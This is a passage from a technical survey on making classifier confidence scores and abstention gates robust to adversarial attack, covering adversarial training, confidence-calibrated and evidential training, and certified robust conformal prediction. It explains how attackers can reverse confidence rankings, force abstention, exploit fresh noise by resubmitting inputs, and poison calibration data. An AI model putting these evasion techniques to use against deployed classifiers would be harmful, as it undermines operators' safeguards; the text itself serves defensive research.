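The method needs no further training and works with models that the operator can't inspect. Sarkar and colleagues report that in captioning, choosing between similar captions and classification, it gave a better trade-off between release rate and selective risk than the simple gate and other baselines. A general collection of image-caption pairs was enough for good results, though examples from the intended field usually helped.

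They aim to catch errors caused by poorly matched images and text, by ambiguity and by rare inputs. Their problem formulation has no attacker, and their listed contributions don't include a test against an adaptive attack. They expect a wrong caption to fit the image poorly because a different model wrote the caption than the one checking it. This is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker who knows both models can optimize an image against both at once, as Carlini and Wagner did with a network and its detector. The retrieval step depends on the image's vector, which changes with the pixels as the representations in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors do. An attacker who can add image-caption pairs to the collection may not need to alter the image, because those pairs can support a wrong caption.

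## Training a model so that its confidence resists attack

Most of the detectors in the previous section examine a network trained in the usual way. An operator can also train the network so that its confidence is harder for an attacker to change, or so that an attack changes it in a less harmful direction.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst version of it that an attacker could make within the perturbation budget:

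$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The loss $L$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax value of the true label $y$. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the resulting input.

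The adversarial training loss treats each example separately and never compares right answers with wrong ones, so training can protect the predicted label without protecting the ranking of answers by confidence. An attack that reverses this ranking, like Galil and El-Yaniv's, changes no answers and so does not affect robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked inputs).

### Whether it protects confidence anyway

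Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that adversarial training does protect confidence to some extent. Their theory covers two labels. Let $z$ be the true probability of the first label, $\alpha$ the probability the network gives it, and $\beta$ the amount by which an attacker can shift the network's output. The expected loss under attack is

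$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

which is lowest at $\alpha = z-\beta(2z-1)$. If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best output is 0.82, so the network becomes less confident than the evidence warrants. They infer that an overconfidence attack has further to go. For underconfidence attacks, they point out that with two labels uncertainty is highest at a tie, and a robust network has fewer inputs that an attacker can push that far.

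The argument about overconfidence is weaker for a gate than for someone who reads the scores directly. If every score is lower, the operator will probably lower the threshold to keep the release rate up, which largely removes the extra distance the attacker would have to cover.

Ledda and colleagues did target uncertainty in their experiments. They took 23 published models with adversarial training and searched for the lowest and highest entropy they could produce for each image within the budget. Entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and about 2.30 when ten labels are equally likely. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average difference between the two extremes ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 for 14 of the 15 models. The other model scored 0.15, but they consider that result unreliable because the model's design hampers gradient-based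 attacks. On ImageNet, with half the budget, the average difference ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, and the maximum possible entropy is 6.91.

Every model in these tables was adversarially trained, so we can't tell from them how much the training helped. The tables do show that robust accuracy is a poor guide to robust confidence. One CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 52.5% had an average difference of 0.34, while another with a robust accuracy of 63.9% had the largest average difference, 0.92.

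Ledda and colleagues also mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes and tried to separate them by entropy. Without an attack, six models had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84. After an overconfidence attack on the unfamiliar images, five models' scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, and the sixth's fell to 0.35, worse than chance. The researchers count this as robustness because small changes can make an undefended model less uncertain about every unfamiliar image than about any familiar one, but that is a low standard for deciding whether to release an answer.

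### Measuring errors that get past the gate

Adversarial selective risk measures the answer and the gate together. Let $x'$ be the altered input and $u(x')$ its uncertainty. At a release rate $c$, the risk is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(c)=\Pr\big[\hat y(x')\ne y \,\big|\, u(x')\le\tau\big],\quad\text{with $\tau$ chosen so that } \Pr[u(x')\le\tau]=c.$$

This definition sets the threshold on attacked inputs, which an operator doesn't have in advance. It can therefore miss an underconfidence attack. If the attack lowers every score without changing their order, the evaluator lowers the threshold to match and the risk stays the same. But a deployed gate with a fixed threshold might withhold every answer.

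Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, set the threshold on unaltered images instead. They choose it so that the gate withholds at most 1% of the correct answers on held-out images, then leave it alone. With $c(x)$ for the top softmax value, their robust error is

$$\frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\ \mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n]}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}.$$

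The denominator is the number of images for which at least one permitted version gets an answer released. The numerator is the number for which the attacker can get a wrong answer released. As in Tramèr's definition of robustness, abstaining on an altered image is never a failure, even if the change is tiny and the model's answer was right.

### Teaching low confidence along the attack

Stutz and colleagues suspect that standard adversarial training generalises poorly because it requires high confidence on attacked images. A network can't sensibly extend high confidence in one label to every surrounding input, since some of those inputs belong to other classes, but it can extend low confidence more safely.

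Their method trains on half unaltered and half attacked images. The attack searches for the change that gives any wrong label the highest confidence, so it aims at the gate as well as the label. Training then asks the network for a mixture of the true label and an even spread over all $K$ labels:

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\text{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$

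Here $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the true label, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. With ten labels and their setting of $\rho=10$, an unaltered image has a target of 1 for its true label. The target falls to 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and to 0.101 at half the budget, almost the same as the target for each of the other nine labels.

A small example shows why this can reduce accuracy less than standard adversarial training does. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and with different labels, and 30% of queries are the first one. Standard adversarial training pushes the model towards both labels at both points, so the best it can do is always give the more common label, which is wrong 30% of the time. The new method trains the model to give low confidence on an attacked example and the true label on an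 unaltered one. With $\lambda=0$ at that distance, the best classifier makes no errors.

They trained on changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value and tested other changes too. The table gives error rates in percent, with the gate in place in every row except the first. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its attacked version. They used a published TRADES model with about ten times as many parameters as their own.

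| Change to the image | House numbers, standard adversarial training | House numbers, calibrated | CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no gate | 3.4 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| None | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.03 per value (used in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 43.5 | 68.4 |
| 0.06 per value | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 92.4 |
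| Euclidean distance of 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| Changes adding up to 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 58.8 |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 36.9 | 23.0 |

The method generalises to other distances, and on house numbers it is better in every row. On CIFAR-10, though, the attacker could still get a wrong answer released for about two-thirds of the images at the budget used in training, and for nearly all at twice that budget. Withholding up to 5% of correct answers instead of 1% improved the results only slightly.

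The best part of the result is the accuracy on clean images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an error of 8.3% without a gate and 7.4% with one. The calibrated network had a higher error without the gate, 10.1%, but a lower error with it, 6.7%. The calibrated network also did well on unfamiliar inputs. When an attacker modified random noise to raise the network's confidence, the gate released an answer for 75.0% of the images with standard adversarial training and for none with the calibrated network.

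Stutz and colleagues attacked the gate directly, using seven kinds of attack and many starting points, and counted an image as broken if any attempt succeeded. On images of house numbers, the calibrated network's error was 23.6% under the best single attack and 39.1% under all the attacks combined. For a network with standard adversarial training, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. The calibrated network's training makes its confidence nearly flat around each image, which gives an attack little slope to follow, so a more thorough search might find more errors.

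The same design makes it easy for an attacker to force the model to abstain. The attacker only has to move the image in the direction in which the model was trained to have low confidence.

### A second score, and a price for abstaining

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, leave the softmax value as it is and train a second output to correct it. Let $p_y(x)$ be the softmax value of the true label, $c(x)$ the top softmax value and $A(x)$ the second output, which lies between 0 and 1. Their "rectified" confidence is $c(x)A(x)$, and training adds the term

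$$\text{BCE}\big(c(x)A(x),\ p_y(x)\big)$$

to the loss of adversarial training. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two values match.

Suppose the model gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.15. If the animal is a cat, $A$ should be 1 and the rectified score 0.80. If it is a dog, $A$ should be about 0.19 and the rectified score 0.15. When the top softmax value is above 0.5, the true label's value is also above 0.5 if the answer is correct, and below 0.5 if it is wrong. If the second output were perfect, a gate that required both the top softmax value and the rectified score to exceed 0.5 would therefore accept all of these correct answers and reject all of the wrong ones.

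The difficulty is that such an output would have to indicate correctly whether the answer is right. Pang and colleagues prove that the separation still holds with a limited error in $A$ if the confidence threshold is stricter, but nothing guarantees that the error stays limited on an attacked input. An attacker can alter $A$ by changing pixels, just as Carlini and Wagner altered the outputs of the detectors they broke. Pang and colleagues did include adaptive attacks in their tests.

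Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, change what counts as a failure. Releasing a wrong answer costs 1, releasing the right one costs 0, and abstaining costs an amount that depends on how far the attacker moved the input. One of their cost functions is

$$\ell(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{t},$$

where $r$ is the size of the change. With $t=1$, abstaining on an unaltered input costs 1, abstaining at a quarter of the budget costs 0.75, and abstaining at the full budget costs nothing. The attacker picks whichever change costs the system most.

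This describes the operator's interests better than treating every abstention on an altered input as free. A very small change may come from a camera or from image compression, and a gate that abstains on such changes will be nearly useless. A large change is stronger evidence of an attack. However, the prices are arbitrary, and an operator who pays 5 for every review pays that amount regardless of the size of the change.

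Their gate starts with an adversarially trained classifier. It searches a small neighbourhood around each query for an input that the classifier labels differently, and abstains if it finds one. The gate in Tramèr's proof is similar but checks every nearby input, whereas this one searches with a gradient attack. The attack adds computation to every query, and an attacker can look for an input on which the search fails. Chen and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, including types of change that they had not used in training.

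### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (July 2026) proposes a method meant to keep the whole prediction, including its uncertainty, stable under attack. The network assigns each label $j$ evidence $e_j\ge 0$. The values $\alpha_j=e_j+1$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. The average probability of label $j$ is $\bar\pi_j=\alpha_j/S$, where $S=\sum_j\alpha_j$.

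With evidence of 7, 0 and 0 for three labels, the parameters are 8, 1 and 1, and the average probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With parameters of 80, 10 and 10, the averages are the same, but the distribution is much narrower because there is more evidence. The paper's gate uses only the entropy of the averages, so it would treat these two cases the same way. The amount of evidence affects the gate only through training.

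The loss has two parts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha,y)+\beta\,D(\log\alpha,\log\alpha')\big].$$

The first part of the loss applies to unaltered images and, in the main equations, is $-\log(\alpha_y/S)$ plus a penalty on evidence for wrong labels. The second part penalises drift, the difference $D$ between the logarithms of the parameters $\alpha$ for an image and $\alpha'$ for its attacked version. During training, the attack is optimised to maximise this drift, whether or not the label changes.

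If no $\log\alpha_j$ moves by more than $\rho$, no average probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. At $\rho=0.05$, for example, a probability of 0.80 can't fall below 0.72. The entropy then also changes little, so the gate's decision stays the same unless the input was near the threshold. Training reduces the drift on the training images, but it doesn't guarantee that the drift will stay within any given $\rho$ on a new input.

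The researchers compared the method with six others on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two networks, four ways of varying the training images and three runs of each. Their main test was AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that try to change the label, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with the larger network and basic image variation. Average selective risk is the mean selective risk over all release rates. With weight perturbation, training also guards against small harmful changes to the parameters. IKL-AT is a TRADES-like method with a modified measure of difference.

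| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average selective risk under AutoAttack | AUROC under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 15.4% | 0.975 |
| The same, with weight perturbation | 85.3% | 53.6% | 14.6% | 0.966 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 17.1% | 0.930 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.9% | 55.9% | 14.7% | 0.939 |
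| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 14.9% | 0.932 |
| TRADES-EMFF, which also uses evidence | 85.0% | 50.4% | 19.0% | 0.932 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 13.4% | 0.970 |

IKL-AT has the highest accuracy under attack, but standard training with weight perturbation has a lower selective risk because it ranks its answers better. This is direct evidence that protecting the label is not enough. The evidential method's AUROC is no higher than that of standard adversarial training, but it has the lowest risk because it combines that quality of ranking with nearly the best accuracy.

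Selective risk at a particular release rate is less encouraging. With another form of image variation, the gate could release only 26% of answers for TRADES with weight perturbation, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF while keeping the risk under AutoAttack to 5%. The evidential method released more in the researchers' chart. But the model's accuracy limits even an ideal gate. If the model is right on 56% of attacked images, an ideal gate has a selective risk of 6.7% when it releases 60% of answers and 30% when it releases 80%.

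The evidential method's advantage also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, with the larger network and basic image variation, IKL-AT had an average selective risk of 35.0% under AutoAttack, lower than the evidential method's 37.7%. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller network and one kind of image variation, standard adversarial training matched the evidential method under attack (18.3% for both) and had a lower risk on unaltered images (3.8% against 5.2%).

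Removing the drift penalty from the method reduced accuracy to 39% on unaltered images and 1% under attack. Removing weight perturbation reduced accuracy under attack from 56% to 50%. Replacing the special attack on the evidence with an ordinary attack on the label made little difference to accuracy and slightly improved the ranking. The drift penalty therefore seems to matter most, and using an attack that targets uncertainty during training seems unnecessary.

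The clean accuracy of 88.2% is about 3 points higher than the other methods in the table achieve, but the comparison includes no ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't show the full loss of accuracy from training for robustness. The main test of different budgets stops at 8/255. The method also beat IKL-AT when the researchers measured changes by Euclidean distance, but each comparison used only one kind of attack. The experiments therefore don't seem to test whether training against one kind of change protects against another, as those of Stutz and colleagues did.

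A bigger weakness is that the attacks in the evaluation targeted the label and not the gate. On the smaller network with basic image variation, a plain 20-step PGD attack reduced the evidential model's accuracy less than AutoAttack did, but it did more damage to the confidence ranking. Accuracy fell to 55.4% under PGD and 50.9% under AutoAttack. The average selective risk was 23.2% under PGD and 17.1% under AutoAttack, and the AUROC was 0.776 under PGD and 0.957 under AutoAttack.

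A likely reason is that AutoAttack, as people usually run it, returns the original image when it fails to change the answer. The correct answers then keep their full confidence, which makes them easy to tell from the wrong ones. PGD alters every image, so it also lowers the confidence of many answers that remain correct.

Stronger PGD attacks also reduce the method's lead. One comparison used 100-step attacks and entropy as the score for every model. Averaged across release rates, a gate would release a wrong answer for 13.1% of all images with the evidential method and 13.4% with TRADES with weight perturbation. These attacks were not designed to reverse the ranking, so the risk could be considerably higher against one that was.

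## Prediction sets with guarantees under bounded attack

Training can make a confidence score harder to attack, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the score can move on a new input. Robust conformal prediction starts from a proven limit on how much an attacker can change a nonconformity score. The operator uses that limit to build prediction sets that keep their set coverage under attack.

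### How a bound on the score restores coverage

Split conformal prediction includes in its prediction set every label whose nonconformity score is at or below the cutoff. Its guarantee requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, and an attacker who alters only the new input breaks that exchangeability.

Suppose the target coverage is 90%, the cutoff is 0.62, and an attacker can move any score by at most 0.10. Out of 100 inputs, 10 have a true label that scores above 0.62, so their sets miss it even without an attack. Another 25 have a true label that scores between 0.52 and 0.62. The attacker can raise those scores above the cutoff, which removes the true label from all 25 sets and lowers coverage to 65%.

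The attack can also get a wrong answer past a gate that releases only single-label sets. Suppose the true label scores 0.58 and a wrong label scores 0.66, so the set contains only the true label. The attacker raises the true label's score to 0.68 and lowers the wrong label's score to 0.56. The set now contains only the wrong label, so the gate releases it.

The remedy is to raise the cutoff by the largest possible change, to 0.72. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $q$ the ordinary cutoff and $\Delta$ the largest change in any score. A true label with $s(x,y)\le q$ must have $s(x',y)\le q+\Delta$, so

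$$\Pr[s(x',y)\le q+\Delta]\ \ge\ \Pr[s(x,y)\le q]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds even though the system never receives $x$, the original input. That input is still exchangeable with the calibration examples, and the bound extends its guarantee to the altered input. In the example of the wrong release, both labels now fall below 0.72, so the gate abstains.

The price is larger sets for everyone. Take an unaltered input whose three labels score 0.30, 0.66 and 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.62 the set contains one label and the gate releases it. With 0.72 the set contains two and the gate abstains, although nobody attacked. (These scores can't be 1 minus a softmax value, since the three softmax values would add up to 1.14. They could come from a score that rates each label separately, like the one below.)

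### Three ways to bound the change

The simplest bound comes from the network's design. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $L\cdot d$. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, train networks in which each logit has a constant of 1. They turn the logit $z_y$ of label $y$ into the nonconformity score

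$$s(x,y)=1-\text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{z_y-b}{T}\Big),$$

where $b$ and $T$ are settings. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and its steepest slope is 1/4, so a change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ moves the score by at most $\varepsilon/(4T)$. With $T=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, that is the 0.10 of the example.

This bound is the same for every input, so it only shifts the cutoff, and the robust sets are ordinary conformal sets with a higher coverage target. On ImageNet, with a 90% target and a perturbation budget of 0.02 in Euclidean distance, the sets contained the true label for 97.4% of test images and averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels. The method needs only one model run per image, but it requires a specially built network. Standard transformers don't qualify because their attention layers have no such constant.

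A neural-network verifier computes a separate bound for each input. One basic technique tracks ranges through the network. For example, if two values each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation combines extremes that can't occur together. Jeary and others applied verifiers to conformal prediction in 2024, in two versions. The operator either verifies every query or verifies only the calibration examples and then runs the model once per query. Massena and colleagues couldn't apply the verifier method to ImageNet because the computation required grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers. On CIFAR-10, the reported sets averaged about 4.45 of the ten labels at a radius of 0.02.

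Randomised smoothing works with any model, including one the operator can only query. The system adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the scores. Two nearby inputs produce largely the same noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much, however abruptly the model itself behaves. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average score is $p$, then a change of length $r$ can raise the average to at most

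$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, an average of 0.62 can rise to 0.79 at most.

Gendler and others introduced this approach to conformal prediction in 2022. Their proof used exact average scores, but a computer can only estimate these from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and the original method did not correct for the estimation error. Yan and others showed in 2024 that correcting for this error made the prediction sets include every label, and they proposed a modified score that made the sets smaller. CAS, another method from 2024, uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of their average. These methods needed around 10,000 model runs per input to produce acceptably small sets.

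With fewer runs, they can fail completely. When Massena and colleagues gave CAS 1,024 runs per ImageNet image, at the same radius of 0.02, every set contained all 1,000 labels. This happened partly because the method needs a reliable estimate for every label of every query. If all the estimates together may fail 1% of the time, then with 200 calibration examples and 1,000 labels, each estimate may fail only 0.0008% of the time and so needs a very large allowance for error.

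### Fewer model runs

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) replaces the average score with the share of noisy copies in which a label's softmax value (or another score that is higher for a better fit) reaches a threshold $\tau$. The set includes every label whose share is at least 60%, and the operator chooses $\tau$ so that 90% of the true labels in the calibration data meet this requirement.

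To make the sets robust, the operator asks how low a 60% vote could fall under attack. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$ the answer is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.6)-0.5\big)\approx 0.40,$$

so the robust set includes every label with at least 40% of the votes. This number depends on nothing about the image or the model, so the operator calculates it once, whereas CAS needs a calculation for each calibration example. Counting votes also permits the exact binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for selective risk, which usually leaves a smaller allowance for sampling error than the bounds for averages do.

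On CIFAR-10, with 90% coverage, a radius of 0.25 and $\sigma=0.5$, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's sets averaged 2.8 labels, compared with 3.3 for CAS. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a radius of 0.5, where CAS was close to failing, the averages were 3.5 and 7.8. Both methods used 2,000 runs per image in these tests, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that about 150 are enough for their method to give small sets on CIFAR-10.

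More noise makes the images harder to classify, which makes the sets larger. At a radius of 0.06, they averaged 1.5 labels with a noise level of $\sigma=0.12$ and 2.4 with $\sigma=0.5$. But with more noise the sets also grow more slowly as the radius increases, so an operator has to decide how large an attack to guard against before choosing $\sigma$.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), reduces the cost to one run. The system adds noise once to each calibration example and once to each query, then applies split conformal prediction with a stricter target. For a particular query, let $\beta$ be the probability, over the random noise, that the set contains the true label. An attack can lower it to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta)-r/\sigma)$ at worst. This function is convex, which means that the average over many queries with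 different values of $\beta$ is at least as high as if they all had the average $\beta$. The operator can therefore apply the formula to average coverage directly. To keep 90% under attack with $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, the target on unattacked inputs has to be

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)+0.5\big)\approx 96.3\%.$$

The table gives the results for ResNet networks with $\sigma=0.5$ and a guarantee of 90% under attack.

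| Radius | CIFAR-10: average set size (of 10) | ImageNet: average set size (of 1,000) | ImageNet: sets with at most one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 14 | 13.9% |
| 0.12 | 2.9 | 18 | 12.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 34 | 8.2% |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 98 | 3.6% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 275 | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, the voting method needed about 150 runs to produce sets as small as the single-run method's, and with 200 runs its sets were slightly smaller. Using fewer runs matters most for large models. A pipeline that removes noise with a diffusion model and then classifies with a vision transformer took 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images with one run each, and 71 minutes with 128 runs each.

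At a radius of 0.75, the stricter target is about 99.7%. The sets jump to ten labels there because the experiment's roughly 205 calibration images were too few to give a finite cutoff. About 370 images would have been enough for one, though the sets might still have been large.

Massena and colleagues report smaller prediction sets than smoothing methods produce, while Zargarbashi and colleagues report that single-run smoothing beats both Lipschitz bounds and verifiers at small radii on CIFAR-10. However, Massena and colleagues tested smoothing with CAS on a ResNet-50, whereas Zargarbashi and colleagues used a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy on clean images. Smoothing has the advantage of working with the best available model, but these results don't show that its bound is tighter for a given network.

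The single-run guarantee is an average over both the noise and the inputs. If the operator reuses the same noise, an attacker who knows it can break coverage, so every query needs a fresh draw. But an attacker who can resubmit an altered image then gets a new chance of a wrong answer with each draw. If the image gives a wrong single-label set on 5% of draws, sending it 20 times gives a 64% chance that the wrong answer is released at least once. Limiting repeated queries or averaging the noise over many runs would reduce this risk.

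### How large the certified changes are

The radii in these papers are Euclidean distances over the whole image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.25 allows a change of about 0.0045 to each, slightly more than one step in an ordinary image file. The usual budget in the previous section, 8/255 per value, allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, a radius of 0.25 allows a change of one step to about 4,000 of the 150,528 values. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, with a budget of 0.005 per value, could move such an image by up to 1.94, more than any radius in the table.

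The guarantees therefore cover much weaker attackers than those who did the most damage to confidence scores. An attacker who rotates the image or covers part of it with a sticker may easily exceed the radius. Some certificates use other distances (the voting method has a version that uses the sum of all changes and needs no random sampling), but the operator must always specify the distance and the radius in advance.

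### From set coverage to released answers

Coverage under attack is an average over all inputs, but a gate that releases an answer only when the prediction set contains a single label may answer very few of them. As with ordinary prediction sets, the selective risk, which is the error rate among released answers, can be as high as the miss rate divided by the release rate. For ImageNet at a radius of 0.25, the permitted miss rate is 10% and the release rate is at most 8.2%, so the guarantee would hold even if every released answer were wrong.

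The actual result is much better when nobody attacks. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that on ordinary images the small sets contained the true label more often than the 90% target. The certificate doesn't extend this measured result to attacked images. To certify a selective risk of 5% with 8% of answers released, an operator would need a miss rate of 0.4%. That stricter target would make the sets larger and lower the release rate further.

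The certificate also doesn't protect the ranking of answers. It bounds how often sets miss the true label, but even when that bound holds, an attack can make the sets of correct answers larger than those of wrong ones. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the original inputs either. In the earlier example of one wrong answer repeated 200 times, the attacker changed no pixels, so a bound on pixel changes doesn't help.

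An operator could also keep the smaller ordinary sets and calculate how far their coverage might fall. Massena and colleagues do this by counting, on fresh labelled data, how many true labels would stay in the set after the worst possible change. In the first example, only true labels that score 0.52 or less are sure to stay, and these make up 65% of the total. They then apply a binomial bound to allow for random error, and correct it so that the result holds for all radii at once. They point out that an earlier bound of this kind by Gendler and others was invalid because it reused the calibration data, which is the same mistake as choosing a threshold and testing it on the same examples. A 2024 paper repeated the error.

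This approach gives the operator small prediction sets and a known lower bound on coverage under attack. But it doesn't make attacks harder, so it suits systems that are rarely attacked.

### Calibrating on attacked examples

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration examples instead of using certificates. The operator alters each example to make the model's prediction worse, then sets the cutoff from the altered examples' nonconformity scores. If the attacker later uses the same method with the same strength, the altered query is exchangeable with the altered calibration examples, so the ordinary guarantee applies.

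The operator usually doesn't know the attacker's strength, so Qian and Xing analyse what happens when it differs. Calibrating with a stronger attack raises the cutoff, which raises coverage and enlarges the sets. They then ask for which test strengths coverage stays within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%. For small changes, the length of that range is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{\|\nabla f\|\,g},$$

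where $\beta$ is the tolerance (here 0.03), $\|\nabla f\|$ measures how quickly the model's probability for the true label changes with the input, and $g$ is the density of scores near the cutoff. If the gradient is 2 and the density 1, the range has a length of 0.015. Calibrating with a stronger attack moves this range towards stronger test attacks but doesn't make it longer. An operator who prepares for strong attacks may therefore give up the band for weak ones, where coverage will be too high and the sets unnecessarily large. A less sensitive model does make the range longer, which is one reason to combine the method with adversarial training. Qian and Xing also argue that adversarial training makes the sets smaller.

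The method needs no noisy copies or special network, and the operator can use budgets far larger than the certified radii. But the result depends on the attack used for calibration. Qian and Xing use a single gradient step both to calibrate and to test. An attacker who takes many steps within the same budget will usually raise the true label's score further, and some true labels will then fall outside the sets. Their analysis also assumes smooth score distributions and drops terms that matter for large changes. The method is useful for choosing a cutoff against a known kind of attack, but it gives no worst-case guarantee.

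### Certifying that the label is stable

If a gate releases only one label, a certificate for that label may be more useful than a prediction set. Randomised smoothing can provide one by proving that no change to the input within the radius would alter the majority vote over noisy copies. This takes about 2,000 model runs per input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) avoid most of that computation by using a substitute whose error rate they can bound.

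The substitute for the full certificate adds noise to the input once and approves the label if its softmax value exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, notes which ones it can't certify, and picks the loosest threshold that approves few enough of them. A false approval occurs when the system approves a label that the attacker has changed. To guarantee at most 5% false approvals under attacks of radius 0.14, with $\sigma=0.5$, the rate of approving uncertifiable images must stay below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-0.28)$, or about 2.7%, when the images are unattacked.

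| Method (ImageNet, ResNet-50, radius 0.14) | Model runs per image | Labels approved | Approved and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 2,000 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Cheap substitute | 51 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| Substitute first, then the full certificate if it rejects | 829 on average | 72.4% | not given here |

The substitute makes its decision in one run, and the other 50 runs produce the label by majority vote. The combined method approves 2.3 percentage points more than the full certificate. The extra approvals are all cases in which the substitute approved a label that the full certificate couldn't prove stable, so they are not an improvement.

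The last column matters more for deciding whether to release an answer. A fifth of the labels that the full certificate approved were stable but wrong. The share was 13.5% for the substitute that needs less computation, perhaps because its threshold favours confident answers. Neither method bounds this kind of error, so the operator would have to measure selective risk separately.

The 5% also applies to all inputs, not only the approved ones, so with 56% approved, up to 9% of approvals could be labels that an attacker had changed. The gap in approvals between the substitute and the full certificate also widens quickly as the radius grows. At 0.5, the substitute approved 29% of labels, compared with 55% for the full certificate, and at 0.75 no threshold met the requirement. With text, when an attacker could insert two tokens (words or parts of words) into a news article, the substitute approved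 45% of topic labels, compared with 78% for the full certificate.

Still, this is the closest of these methods to the gate Papernot described, a confidence threshold that the system can check on every query. The guarantee bounds how often manipulation gets through. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the attacker doesn't control which original inputs arrive.

### Poisoned calibration data

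All these methods set the cutoff using data the operator trusts. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski explicitly assume that the calibration set is clean and that only test inputs may be altered. An attacker who can tamper with the calibration examples doesn't have to keep the changes within any radius.

In the earlier case of 99 calibration examples, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose an attacker replaces ten random examples with mislabelled ones. The model gives the false labels very low probabilities, so their nonconformity scores are close to 1. Only 89 genuine scores remain, so the 90th smallest score now comes from a mislabelled example. With a cutoff near 1, almost every set contains almost every label, and a gate that releases only single-label sets abstains on nearly everything.

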